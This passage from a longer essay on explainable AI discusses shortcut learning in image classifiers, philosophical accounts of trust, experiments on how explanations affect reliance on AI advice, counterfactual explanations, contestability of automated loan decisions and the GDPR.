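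A plant biologist decided that the background was never a good reason for a diagnosis and marked the leaf in each image as the only relevant part. The researchers retrained the network with a version of Ross and colleagues' "right reasons" penalty. Its accuracy on the original kind of image fell to 95 percent, but its maps now covered only the leaf, and often the diseased spots.

To test whether this was an improvement, the researchers replaced the background in the test images. With one replacement colour, the original network fell to 50 percent, the same as guessing, while the retrained one scored 82 percent. With another colour, the scores were 81 and 87 percent. The retraining helped both times, but how much it helped depended heavily on how the researchers imitated new conditions. It didn't work on ordinary colour photographs, where the network kept using the background whatever settings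 the researchers tried, probably because the leaf itself provided less useful information.

Gurram and colleagues' more recent attempt had similarly mixed results. They trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images with lesions erased and on matching controls. It wrongly reported only 9.6 percent of erased lesions as present in the main test and 8.3 percent in datasets from new sources, where three of the commercial models reported 32 to 42 percent. But it recognised only 47.6 percent of the lesion images in those datasets, compared with 74.1 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. On unedited pairs of colonoscopy images, one with a polyp and one from the same patient without, it was no better than before the training. After the researchers added unedited images to the training data, the model did much better on unedited pairs from a hospital it had not trained on, but the share of erased lesions it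 reported in the datasets from new sources rose to 22.0 percent.

The first version had apparently learned something about edited images that didn't carry over to real ones. Developers who train and test a model on altered images may be measuring how well it has learned their alterations. They need a different kind of final test, preferably with unedited images.

Retraining a model with data from the hospital that will use it raises the same problem, and that hospital can then no longer serve as an outside test. Ben Ahmed and colleagues gave their Covid network 80 images of each kind from new sources, and its accuracy on those sources improved. They then mapped what the network relied on, but could not tell from the maps whether it had learned the signs of the disease or just the new hospitals' quirks.

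It may be easier to remove the shortcut before training. DeGrave and Janizek, interviewed for Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, recommend that every hospital in a study contribute images of both sick and healthy patients, and that doctors help identify likely shortcuts in advance. They found that changing the data had a much larger effect than changing the network's design. Results from the five pneumonia networks support this advice, since recognising the hospital lost most of its advantage when disease rates were equal. But balancing the data works only for differences that someone has thought to balance.

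### When the odd feature is real

Correcting a model to match human expectations can also discourage it from using valid evidence. About half of the infected sugar beet samples had no visible spots, and people could not distinguish some of these from healthy leaves in an ordinary photograph. The retrained network could still classify samples without symptoms, mainly by using wavelengths outside the visible range. If the biologist had marked only the spots as relevant, the penalty would have discouraged the network from using any evidence in the samples without spots. She avoided this by marking the whole leaf as relevant, which ruled out the background without requiring the network to diagnose the disease as she would.

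Geirhos and colleagues also point out that people may want a medical model to do better than human experts, so the aim isn't always to match the experts' rule. A hospital that rejected every model whose predictions had an unfamiliar basis would lose some of its best models. This supports the reliabilists' warning against preferring a plausible explanation to careful testing.

If a model relies on an unfamiliar feature, that is a reason to test whether the feature is useful, and it may or may not be. Schramowski and colleagues found that the agar reflected light differently under infected leaves, so in one sense it was a real signal. But a leaf in a field has no agar beneath it. The invisible wavelengths come from the leaf itself, so they could be useful to a farmer, though someone would have to test the network on growing plants to find out. Whether a feature is a shortcut therefore depends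 partly on where people intend to use the model. Steinmann and colleagues make a similar point about the birds, because the water in the background would be relevant if the task were to classify them by habitat.

### Accurate and still objectionable

A model can rely on a wrong basis without ever making more mistakes overall. Suppose Covid is more common among men everywhere, and a model therefore gives every woman a slightly lower score. If the reduction is the right size, it will make the model's predictions more accurate at every hospital. A woman with Covid whose score falls just below the threshold can still complain that the model lowered her score because of other women's health.

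In medicine this complaint may be weak. Doctors openly use age and sex as evidence, and they want the patient to get the right diagnosis as much as she does. The complaint is stronger when a bank refuses a careful payer because of her neighbours' repayment record. If testing shows that the bank's model would make more mistakes without addresses, she can accept that and still think the refusal unfair. The bank's defence is much weaker if another model is equally accurate without addresses, which the Rashomon effect suggests may be possible.

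Testing a model on altered inputs is useful here too, because it shows what the model relies on even when its predictions are correct. The bank could rerun its applications with only the addresses changed to find out which applicants' results depend on where they live. It would still have to decide whether it can justify that dependence to them.

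## Whether explanations make trust better founded

A doctor who learns that a model relied on a scanner mark should discard its prediction. In practice, doctors who see such an explanation may not do so, and explanations may mostly make them more comfortable with whatever the model recommends. Philosophical accounts of trust help define a good outcome, and experiments show how often explanations produce it.

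### Trusting and relying

The philosopher Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trust is more than reliance, because people can betray it. For Baier, trusting someone means depending on their goodwill. Immanuel Kant's neighbours could use him as a clock because his habits were so regular. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Katherine Hawley later proposed that trusting someone means relying on them to meet a commitment. This also explains why the neighbours would have had no complaint, since Kant had never promised to be punctual.

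A model has no goodwill and can't make commitments. Some philosophers conclude that people can rely on a model but can trust only the developers, banks and hospitals behind it. On this view, people can direct complaints to someone who can answer them. Kim and Routledge's account of consent fits this view well, since the customer in their account trusts a company and not its algorithm.

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) think people can trust an AI system if they attribute intentions to it, as users often do. If users don't, the paper calls their attitude reliance. On its account, a person trusts a model if she sees a risk in depending on it, accepts that risk, and believes the model will keep to a "contract", such as being correct or not discriminating by race. For example, a loan officer who depends on a credit score risks lending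 to someone who defaults. Jacovi and colleagues add that "contract" implies an obligation on the developer, so even on this account it is people who owe something when a model fails.

### When trust is warranted

Jacovi and colleagues call trust in a model *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a doctor trusts an accurate diagnostic model because it has an elegant interface. She would trust it just as much if its predictions got worse, so her trust is unwarranted, even if the model never gives her a wrong diagnosis.

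Researchers can test how much of people's trust in a model is warranted by measuring that trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring again. The more the trust rises and falls with the model's quality, the more of it was warranted.

Warranted trust can come from a model's observable reasoning (*intrinsic* trust) or from its behaviour (*extrinsic* trust). In the same way, people trust a doctor because she cites respectable studies or because she has a long record of correct diagnoses. For intrinsic trust, the user must understand how the model actually reasons and find that it matches her prior idea of good reasoning. A layperson may therefore gain no intrinsic trust from a short decision tree about cancer, even though she can follow every step. Extrinsic trust depends on how closely the test cases resemble future cases, so a good score at hospital A is little reason to trust a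 model at hospital B.

Jacovi and colleagues also describe how an explanation can make a model more useful without making it more accurate. Suppose a bank's model predicts correctly for 80 percent of salaried applicants and 20 percent of self-employed ones. If the groups are the same size, the model does no better overall than a coin toss. A loan officer who learns of this pattern from an explanation can follow the model for salaried applicants and ignore it for the others. Her improved ability to tell good predictions from bad ones is a better sign that the explanation worked than a rise in her confidence.

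### Trust without understanding

Babic and colleagues argue that understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. People trust paracetamol and lithium although nobody fully understands how they work. Their trust depends more on clinical trials, regulators, hospitals and their own doctors than on understanding the drugs. If people came to believe that the drug regulator did not care about safety, they would stop trusting the drugs it approved, however much chemists knew about them.

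The example of paracetamol shows that trust doesn't require understanding, but the comparison makes many models seem more trustworthy than they are. An agency independent of the manufacturer can withdraw paracetamol, whereas a credit applicant may have only the bank's assurance that its model works. Babic and colleagues accept that institutions can abuse trust and may seem more credible than they are.

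Their example of understanding without trust is the organ-allocation program with its rule about red sports cars. But on Jacovi and colleagues' account, this is a success for transparency, because people have come to distrust a program that doesn't deserve their trust. The example counts against explanations only if they are meant to increase trust.

In *Black box medicine and transparency*, Ordish, Brigden and Hall (2020) warn against explaining predictions just to increase trust. They cite the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who says that "a blind rush to place more trust" can't solve a crisis of trust. Institutions should try to be trustworthy and give people the evidence they need to place or refuse trust intelligently. Publishing information isn't enough, because the people who need it may find it irrelevant or impossible to follow, as many of Washington's teachers might have found IMPACT's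 technical reports.

### Ignoring good advice and failing to check it

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues asked participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, then showed them a model's answer and let them change their own. The model was 86 percent accurate. Buijsman reports that participants without explanations were right 55.5 percent of the time before they saw the model's answer and 53.9 percent afterwards. He attributes this to participants keeping their first answer in 72 percent of disagreements with the model.

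Stubbornness could explain why good advice brings little benefit, but not why accuracy fell, since people who never change their answers stay as accurate as before. Suppose the model was right about 86 percent of these reviews and its errors were independent of the participants'. If participants had switched to its answer in 28 percent of disagreements, regardless of whether it was right, their accuracy would have risen to about 64 percent. Either they switched disproportionately often when the model was wrong, or the model was less accurate on the reviews they saw than it was overall.

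Buijsman also describes a 2019 experiment by Yin and colleagues that comes close to the test for warranted trust. People agreed with a model 81 percent of the time when told it was 95 percent accurate, and 75 percent of the time when told it was 60 percent accurate. Their reliance changed in the right direction, but only by 6 points for a 35-point difference in stated accuracy.

Professionals can rely too much on a model because it is accurate. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), hired 181 recruiters to review 44 job applications each and paid them a bonus for accuracy. They had to judge candidates only on mathematical ability, which Dell'Acqua could check against test results. Some worked alone, and others received recommendations from a system that was 75 percent accurate, about 85 percent accurate or perfect. Those with a system knew how accurate it was and practised with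 it first. Recruiters with the 85 percent system judged applicants less accurately than those with the 75 percent system, spent less time on each application and were more likely to accept the recommendation automatically.

Dell'Acqua explains this with a model of effort. In a simplified version, a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and checking an application carefully always gives the right answer but costs her C. If the system is right with probability p, she checks only when

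1 − C > p

Suppose a reviewer checks a system's predictions only if she expects more than 20 percent of them to be wrong. If the system is right 75 percent of the time, she checks every application and, assuming her checks are perfect, makes no mistakes. If it is right 85 percent of the time, she follows it without checking and makes 15 mistakes in every 100 applications. Real checks are imperfect, but the more accurate system can still lead to worse decisions.

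Dell'Acqua varied accuracy but not explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether an explanation would have helped. Under the model of effort, an explanation could help by making the recommendation easier to check. If it reduced the effort of checking from 0.2 to 0.1, the recruiter would check the 85 percent system too. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) similarly emphasises whether an explanation lets people verify an answer, and finds that explanations rarely lead people to rely on AI appropriately. An explanation that is easy to read but hard to check could make the problem worse by making the recommendation seem safer to follow.

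### Following a model more and judging it better

An explanation can improve people's accuracy without making them any better at recognising mistakes. Imagine 100 yes-or-no cases in which a model is right 75 times. People follow its correct advice 80 percent of the time and its wrong advice 60 percent of the time. An explanation then raises both rates by 10 points:

- before: 75 × 0.8 + 25 × 0.4 = 70 correct decisions
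- after: 75 × 0.9 + 25 × 0.3 = 75 correct decisions

With explanations, people make five more correct decisions but also accept more of the model's mistakes. Researchers therefore have to measure responses to right advice separately from responses to wrong advice.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from a system that combined a car's photographs with its specifications. Some participants also saw the system's separate predictions from each source. The researchers chose the cars so that the final advice was right 75 percent of the time, whether or not the two predictions agreed. Participants nevertheless treated agreement as a sign of correctness and followed the advice more often when they saw it. Seeing the predictions conflict made no difference to their decisions. Written explanations improved accuracy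 by making people follow correct advice more often, but didn't help them override wrong advice.

Other experiments with explanations have had less encouraging or more mixed results:

- Mishra and colleagues report that in the hotel-review experiment, explanations made people adopt correct advice more often without making them worse at rejecting wrong advice.
- In a pilot described in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people followed wrong advice 62.0 percent of the time without an explanation and 62.5 percent of the time with a list of important features. When the explanation gave predicted outcomes instead, the rate was 70.9 percent.
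- *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found no evidence that listing features, showing similar examples, or doing both improved any form of reliance.
- In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), explanations made no significant difference to people who overestimated their own performance, a group that might especially need help to accept good advice.

Mishra and colleagues also cite two meta-analyses. One found that AI advice improved people's performance and that adding explanations did not improve it further. The other covered 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone.

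A statement of a model's accuracy, which is evidence for extrinsic trust, may help people more than an explanation that appears to show the model's reasoning. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed another experiment on deceptive hotel reviews. It separated two kinds of loss: following the model too much or too little overall, and failing to tell the cases where the model does better from those where the person does. People shown heatmaps of important words and people told the model's accuracy had similar losses of the first kind. Those told the accuracy had smaller losses of the second kind, perhaps because a heatmap doesn't show how often the model is right.

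People may also use explanations instead of checking. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who used the system's explanations tended to report relying on the system more, and those who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the system less. These relationships were fairly small, and the cause may run the other way. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

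Laypeople in such experiments usually have little to lose and little knowledge for judging a model's reasons. Jacovi and colleagues would deny that a task without real risk measures trust. A used-car buyer in an online study may also not know whether a model was right to weight a particular feature. A doctor looking at a chest X-ray should be much better able to judge the model's reasons.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

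Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Each judged two cases alone, then six with a model's predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. About half also saw explanations in the form of images.

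The images explaining the biased model's predictions pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician who understood one of these images had a good reason to ignore the prediction. But the biased model reduced clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The difference of 2.3 points, calculated before rounding, was not statistically significant, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 points to an improvement of 7.2. The explanations may have helped somewhat, but they didn't undo the harm.

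The result also doesn't fit the idea that explanations simply make people agree more with a model. In that case, the explanations should have made the biased model more harmful, but the best estimate is that they made it slightly less harmful. The clinicians may have struggled to understand the images, or noticed that the highlighted area was odd without concluding that the prediction was unsafe.

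Studies of other medical specialists have found small benefits or none. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), a model's advice made clinicians more accurate, but adding explanations didn't improve their accuracy further. The gains in trust and confidence reported in the title are a doubtful benefit without a gain in accuracy. A later study of 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), found that explanations improved accuracy by 2.8 points. With explanations, 34 of the dermatologists became more accurate, 20 became less accurate and 22 stayed the same.

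*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were more accurate when they saw a model's predictions, but adding maps of what the model had relied on did not significantly improve their accuracy further. Because they worked through the conditions in sequence, practice may account for some of the gain. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7 percent) as having a low risk of bias.

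| Clinicians | Accuracy alone | With the model | With the model and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinicians, ordinary model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Hospital clinicians, biased model | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Melanoma study, 2024 | 66.2% | 72.3% | No significant further change |
| Melanoma study, 2025 | Not compared here | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

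Most of these figures combine cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong, so they can't show whether explanations helped anyone catch an error. Only the trial with the biased model was designed to test that directly, and it found no reliable benefit. The evidence that explanations make people more likely to agree with correct advice is stronger than the evidence that they help people reject mistakes, and much of it comes from laypeople.

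### Step-by-step reasoning from a language model

Language models can give clinicians written reasoning instead of a coloured map. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and a scan. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

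Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only its diagnosis. Those who saw a list of possible diagnoses did not score significantly higher than those who worked alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reading the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

Their figures give only limited support to that conclusion. When GPT-4 gave a wrong diagnosis with faulty step-by-step reasoning, radiologists followed it 30.4 percent of the time. They followed wrong diagnoses without such reasoning about as often, 30.6 percent of the time when the brief accompanying text was also wrong and 25.0 percent when it was correct. When the diagnosis was right but the step-by-step reasoning was faulty, they followed it 94.0 percent of the time. They may have recognised the right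 answer for themselves, but the faulty reasoning evidently didn't deter them.

The reasoning group also received better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it wrote out its steps and in 75 percent when it gave a plain diagnosis. The reasoning group's advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference. The advantage was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three forms of advice were right or all three were wrong, though they point out that this excludes cases in which the advice made a larger difference. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so the radiologists could have scored higher by agreeing with it more often.

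The list of diagnoses did worst when its first suggestion was wrong. Radiologists followed the wrong suggestion 63.3 percent of the time when its justification was correct and 80.0 percent of the time when it wasn't. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of anything else. This raises a concern about Buijsman's proposal that AI should suggest possible diagnoses, though his version would also suggest tests, which might keep the doctor looking for evidence.

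The experiment didn't test whether GPT-4's diagnoses depended on the written steps. If the steps helped radiologists as arguments about the patient, they did what defenders of Justifiable AI want a second model to do, and the benefit gives no particular support to transparency.

### Engaging with a model's reasons

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu argue in *Critical Engagement* that transparency has a special value for clinicians. Suppose a doctor favours one treatment and a model recommends another. If the model is opaque and usually more accurate than doctors, she can either keep to a choice that is probably worse or defer to the model without knowing what is wrong with her own judgment. If it is transparent, she might learn that the patient's ethnicity affected the recommendation, investigate, and discover a genetic risk she had overlooked. Lim and colleagues expect doctors who engage with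 models this way to keep their skills and be less likely to follow a model uncritically.

They say this gives hospitals a reason to prefer transparent models, though hospitals must weigh it against any loss of accuracy. They count a post hoc explanation as transparent only if it closely matches how the model works. They also accept that critical engagement takes time, which a doctor in an emergency may not have.

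The trial with the biased model is a problem for Lim and colleagues' argument, because the explanations showed that the model's predictions had a bad basis and the clinicians mostly failed to use this information. Lim and colleagues respond that clinicians need training in how AI works, and that developers should design explanations with clinicians. The 2025 melanoma study gives this some support, since its explanations were designed to resemble a dermatologist's, but 20 of the 76 dermatologists still did worse with them. None of these trials compared trained clinicians with untrained ones, so the response is still a prediction, though a reasonable one.

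A single session with a model may also be too short to show what doctors could learn from it over several years. Lim and colleagues mention researchers who noticed that a model used creatinine, a substance in the blood, to predict how certain cardiac arrest patients would fare. This led to a new score for deciding who should receive a form of life support. Those researchers had time to investigate an unexpected feature, but their success doesn't show that a doctor on a ward would know how to interpret one.

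Lim and colleagues are more cautious about language models that write a justification for whatever another model recommends. They compare such a system to a rhetorician hired by a doctor to defend all her decisions. A patient learns little from his speech about whether a decision was good, because he would have defended a bad one just as persuasively. Hospitals could check whether their explanations have this fault by running Jacovi and colleagues' test when training clinicians. They would give the model a known defect in some practice cases and see whether clinicians with explanations stopped following its recommendations sooner than clinicians without them.

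## What affected people can contest, and what the law entitles them to know

A clinician who suspects that a prediction is wrong can set it aside, but a refused loan applicant has to persuade the bank to do so, usually without having seen the model or her own file. She needs evidence of a mistake, which the bank has little reason to volunteer.

### The smallest change that would have altered the decision

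In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving people counterfactual explanations, which tell them what would have changed the result without having to explain how the model works. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refused her application at an income of £30,000 but would have approved it at £45,000.

To find one, a program turns training around. Training keeps the borrowers' data fixed and adjusts the model's weights. Here the program keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the applicant's data, looking for an altered file x′ that solves

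min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model, x is her real file, y′ is the output she wants, such as a risk of 15 percent, and d is the distance between the two files. In practice the program raises λ step by step until the model's output for x′ is close enough to y′. The distance term keeps the changes small. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring it as

d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

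MAD_k, the median absolute deviation, is how far a typical person's value for feature k lies from the median. Dividing by it makes a change count for less when people vary a lot on that feature. Summing absolute rather than squared differences tends to leave most features unchanged, so the result fits in a sentence.

The choice of distance measure affects which explanation an applicant receives. Suppose the typical deviation is £10,000 for income and £2,000 for debts, and she would get the loan if she earned £6,000 more or owed £3,000 less. Dividing each change by its typical deviation gives distances of 0.6 for income and 1.5 for debts, so the program reports the income change, though she might find it much easier to pay off £3,000 of debt.

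A poor choice of distance measure can also produce nonsense. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance test score and race, which the data recorded as 0 for white and 1 for black. With a simple distance measure, the program suggested a race of −0.3 for one student and an earlier grade average of 8.4 for another, whose real average was 2.7. The results made sense after the researchers changed the measure and allowed only the two recorded values for race. For example, the network would have predicted an average grade for a black student with a test score of 28 if the student had scored 33.5 and been white.

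That statement is evidence that the model used race. The same model's counterfactuals for white students never included race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual which leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. They think large statistical comparisons are better for finding systematic bias.

Counterfactuals help an applicant plan better than the attributions that split the blame equally between missed payments and debts. If the bank refuses only people with both problems, it can tell her that lower debts would have been enough, but if it refuses people with either, it has to tell her that she would also have needed no missed payment. But the method treats each feature as if it could change alone. An applicant who changes jobs to earn more may lose points for having just started a new job. Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave out such connections, partly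 so that people can check their files for errors, since a clerk can mistype an income without changing anything else.

### What it takes to get a decision revoked

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that information that helps someone do better next time is often useless for challenging a decision already made. They distinguish three purposes an explanation can serve. *Justification*, in their sense, concerns whether an institution should use the model at all, for everyone it affects. Babic and colleagues want something narrower, a justification of a single decision. Developers and institutions are responsible for the broader kind, because ordinary people can't test a model's reliability. The other two purposes, recourse and contestability, concern future and past decisions about one person, respectively.

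Recourse is meant for cooperative cases, in which the applicant accepts that the model was right about her and wants advice. When she contests a decision, she believes that something went wrong, and the bank may prefer that she never finds out what. Huang and Grote require fairly little evidence from her. It must show a serious enough possibility of error to make the bank review the case, but it doesn't have to prove that the bank should reverse its decision.

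Huang and Grote consider several ways a decision can go wrong, including discrimination. Suppose an employer's model rejects Kenji, and the smallest change that would have got him the job is one more year of experience. He would also have got it if he had been white. Huang and Grote argue that he may rely on the fact about race even though the program would report the fact about experience. The fact about race gives him grounds to contest the decision but no recourse, so a single statement will rarely provide both.

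Checking for discrimination also takes many counterfactuals, because changing one feature at a time can miss it. A model might reject a black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. With three suspect features there are 7 combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,023.

A model can also be accurate in general and wrong about someone unusual. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue. It would not have predicted this if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern is reasonable, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual helps him argue that he is among the few people the model gets wrong, provided he knows enough about diet and anaemia to see why it matters.

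The last kind of failure is an error in the data. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. If the bank tells her what debt-to-income ratio would have been low enough, she can see that hers already is, but an explanation about something else won't reveal the error. Huang and Grote point out that the bank could simply show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

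The refused loan could involve any of these failures:

| What went wrong | Counterfactual that would help | More direct way to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The file contains another customer's missed payment | "Without the missed payment, you would have been approved" | Show her the file |
| Her street counted against her | "At another address, you would have been approved" | Rerun many applications with only the address changed |
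| She missed payments because she was in hospital | "Without the missed payments, you would have been approved" | Let her explain and have someone consider it |
| The bank's threshold is needlessly strict | None | Make the bank defend the threshold |

A bank might tell a loan applicant that it refused her because she missed payments. If that is false, she can disprove it with her bank statements. Even if it is true, she may object that the general pattern doesn't fit her. The explanation gives her a good start either way, but the bank could truthfully cite her income instead. Huang and Grote borrow the term *explanation hacking* for choosing among true explanations to suit the institution.

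### Letting people ask more than once

Huang and Grote's remedy is to let people choose which changes to test. An applicant could change details of her own file a limited number of times and see what the model would have decided each time.

Letting an applicant test several changes to her application would expose some defects that no single counterfactual reveals. Suppose the bank's model refuses everyone on certain streets and everyone with high debts, and the applicant falls into both groups. If she changes only her address, the model still refuses her, so the address seems harmless. If she lowers only her debts, it refuses her again. If she changes both, it approves her. She can compare the last two answers and learn that the model would refuse her because of her street even if her debts were lower.

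The number of questions must be limited because someone who could ask thousands might reconstruct the model or infer other people's data from its answers. People may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare this with a patient who knows everything about her own life but can't tell the doctor which part of it explains her headaches. Like Vredenburgh, they propose case workers who would suggest questions. Suppose an application has one of twelve possible problems and the bank allows four questions. An applicant who picks questions at random has a 1 in 3 chance of finding the problem. If a case worker can rule out seven of the twelve, her chance rises to 4 in 5.

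All this costs money, and it may help well-off applicants learn which answers to change. Huang and Grote accept both drawbacks and don't say how much is too much. They argue against critics such as Taylor, and Karlan and Kugelberg, that monitoring outcomes or denying the right leaves the individual with nothing to do. Huang and Grote also assume for simplicity that the model decides alone. If a loan officer has the final word, the applicant can learn by asking questions what the model would have recommended, but she would still have to find out how that affected the officer's decision.

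### When the model's grounds conflict with accepted reasons

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) are more doubtful about explanations. They ask what an applicant has proved when an explanation of the model clashes with common sense.

One of their tests compares the conditions sufficient for a model's decision with reasons that people accept. An *anchor* is a set of conditions that nearly always leads to the model's decision in cases close to the applicant's, whatever else changes. For instance, the bank's model might refuse almost every similar applicant who wants a long loan and has little in their current account. An accepted reason is a set of conditions that people consider enough for the opposite decision, such as having savings that would cover the loan. If some people meet both sets of conditions, the model's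 decisions about them conflict with the accepted reason.

Suppose a program makes 1,000 altered copies of the applicant's file, and 600 of them meet the anchor. The model refuses 95 percent of those, or 570, and approves 30. If 80 of the 600 also meet the accepted reason, the model must be refusing at least 50 files that it ought to approve. In general, if an anchor holds with precision 1 − δ, the accepted reason is correct, and

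share of copies meeting both > δ

then the model is wrong about some case near hers. Freiesleben and colleagues try this on German credit records. A simple decision tree refused an applicant on the basis of a current-account category and a loan longer than 31 months. The same conditions covered 83 people in the training data, and the model classed every one of them as a bad risk. Ten of them also met a rule, based on savings, that the researchers treated as a good reason to approve long loans. The records class the refused applicant as a good risk.

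Freiesleben and colleagues stress that a nearby error doesn't show that the model was wrong about the applicant. They prove this with an invented case in which an anchor conflicts with a correct reason and the decision is still right. But the person in that case does not meet that reason herself. If the applicant does meet it, and it is sufficient for approval, then the refusal was wrong about her, and she has a much stronger claim than the paper suggests. She would have to establish that the reason is sufficient. The bank may answer that savings don't outweigh a long record of missed payments, and she and the bank would then be arguing about the reasons for the decision, as Babic and colleagues wanted.

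Their warning applies better to counterfactuals. Another model trained on the same records rejected a request to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. This seems absurd, but the applicant can't conclude that the refusal was the mistake, because the bank can reply that it should have refused the larger loan too. The result mostly discredits the model, which classified 68 percent of the test cases correctly. Approving everybody would have done slightly better, since 70 percent of the applicants in the data were good risks.

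Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three other kinds of evidence, which appeal to the bank's own aim of lending to people who will repay:

- *Incorrect data.* The applicant shows that the file is wrong, and the model approves her when the bank corrects it. This is the strongest of the three, since the bank can hardly object without questioning its own model.
- *Disagreement between equally good models.* The bank trains, say, 100 models in the same way with different random choices, and 70 refuse her while 30 approve her. Whichever answer is correct, a model picked at random had at least a 30 percent chance of getting her case wrong.
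- *Overruling evidence.* The applicant supplies a relevant fact that the model never considered, such as the hospital letter.

The 30 percent describes the bank's way of choosing a model. The refusal could still be correct, so the figure is a better reason for a person to review the case than for the bank to reverse its decision.

The paper supports overruling evidence with a proof that an ideal predictor makes no more mistakes on average when it takes more information into account. This is true if the bank cares equally about lending to someone who defaults and refusing someone who would have repaid, but a bank that refuses anyone with a default risk above 15 percent does not. If 100 applicants each have a 14 percent risk, the bank lends to all of them, and 14 default. Suppose further evidence then divides them into 50 people with a risk of 10 percent and 50 with a risk of 18 percent. The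 bank refuses the riskier 50, of whom 41 would have repaid. Five of the others default, so the bank makes 46 mistakes instead of 14. It still gains, because its threshold implies that a default costs it more than five times as much as a lost customer. So although considering one applicant's letter may help her, collecting more information about everybody may lead the bank to refuse more people who would have repaid.

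### What people want when a machine decides

Experiments suggest that people in the applicant's position value a chance to object separately from an explanation. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Mireia Yurrita and colleagues gave 267 people a loan approval scenario and varied whether the process included explanations, human oversight and a way to contest the decision. Explanations made people feel better informed, and being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected either judgment. These results suggest that a bank that adds reasons to its letter but offers no appeal would address only part of what bothers people.

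The form of the explanation may matter less. In a 2018 paper, Reuben Binns and colleagues compared several styles of explanation, including lists of influential inputs and statements of what would have changed the result, in a laboratory study with 19 people and two online experiments with 325 and 65. The style affected how just the decisions seemed to participants mainly when they could compare several styles, which a real applicant can almost never do. Some participants also had objections that no explanation would fix, such as that it is undignified to reduce a person to a percentage or unfair to judge her by what other people had done.

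All these studies measure whether a decision seems fair. As Wasserman Rozen and colleagues warn, reasons can make a bad decision seem fair too.

Whether people prefer accuracy or explanation depends on the setting. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues (2021) convened two citizens' juries in Britain, each with 18 members, for five days. The jurors compared three AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. They preferred accuracy in two healthcare scenarios, but in two scenarios outside healthcare they valued explanations as much as accuracy or more. They thought explanations would help people improve their prospects and help staff find bias.

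In seven studies with 2,475 participants, Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues (2022) found that people considered it more important to be able to interpret a system when the stakes were high and resources were scarce. In those same conditions, people put accuracy ahead of interpretability if they couldn't have both. The two findings are compatible if people most want explanations where they also have the most to lose from mistakes.

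The choices were hypothetical, and the jurors had far more time to think than survey participants do. The choice may also be artificial for loans, since a bank with many past borrowers may lose little accuracy by using a readable model.

### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, entitles a loan applicant to get a copy of the personal data the bank holds about her and to have mistakes corrected. These rights already cover Aisha's problem. If an institution makes a decision solely by automated means, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, Article 22 also entitles her to ask for a person to intervene, to give her point of view and to contest the decision. Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, also mentions an explanation of the decision, but recitals aren't binding.

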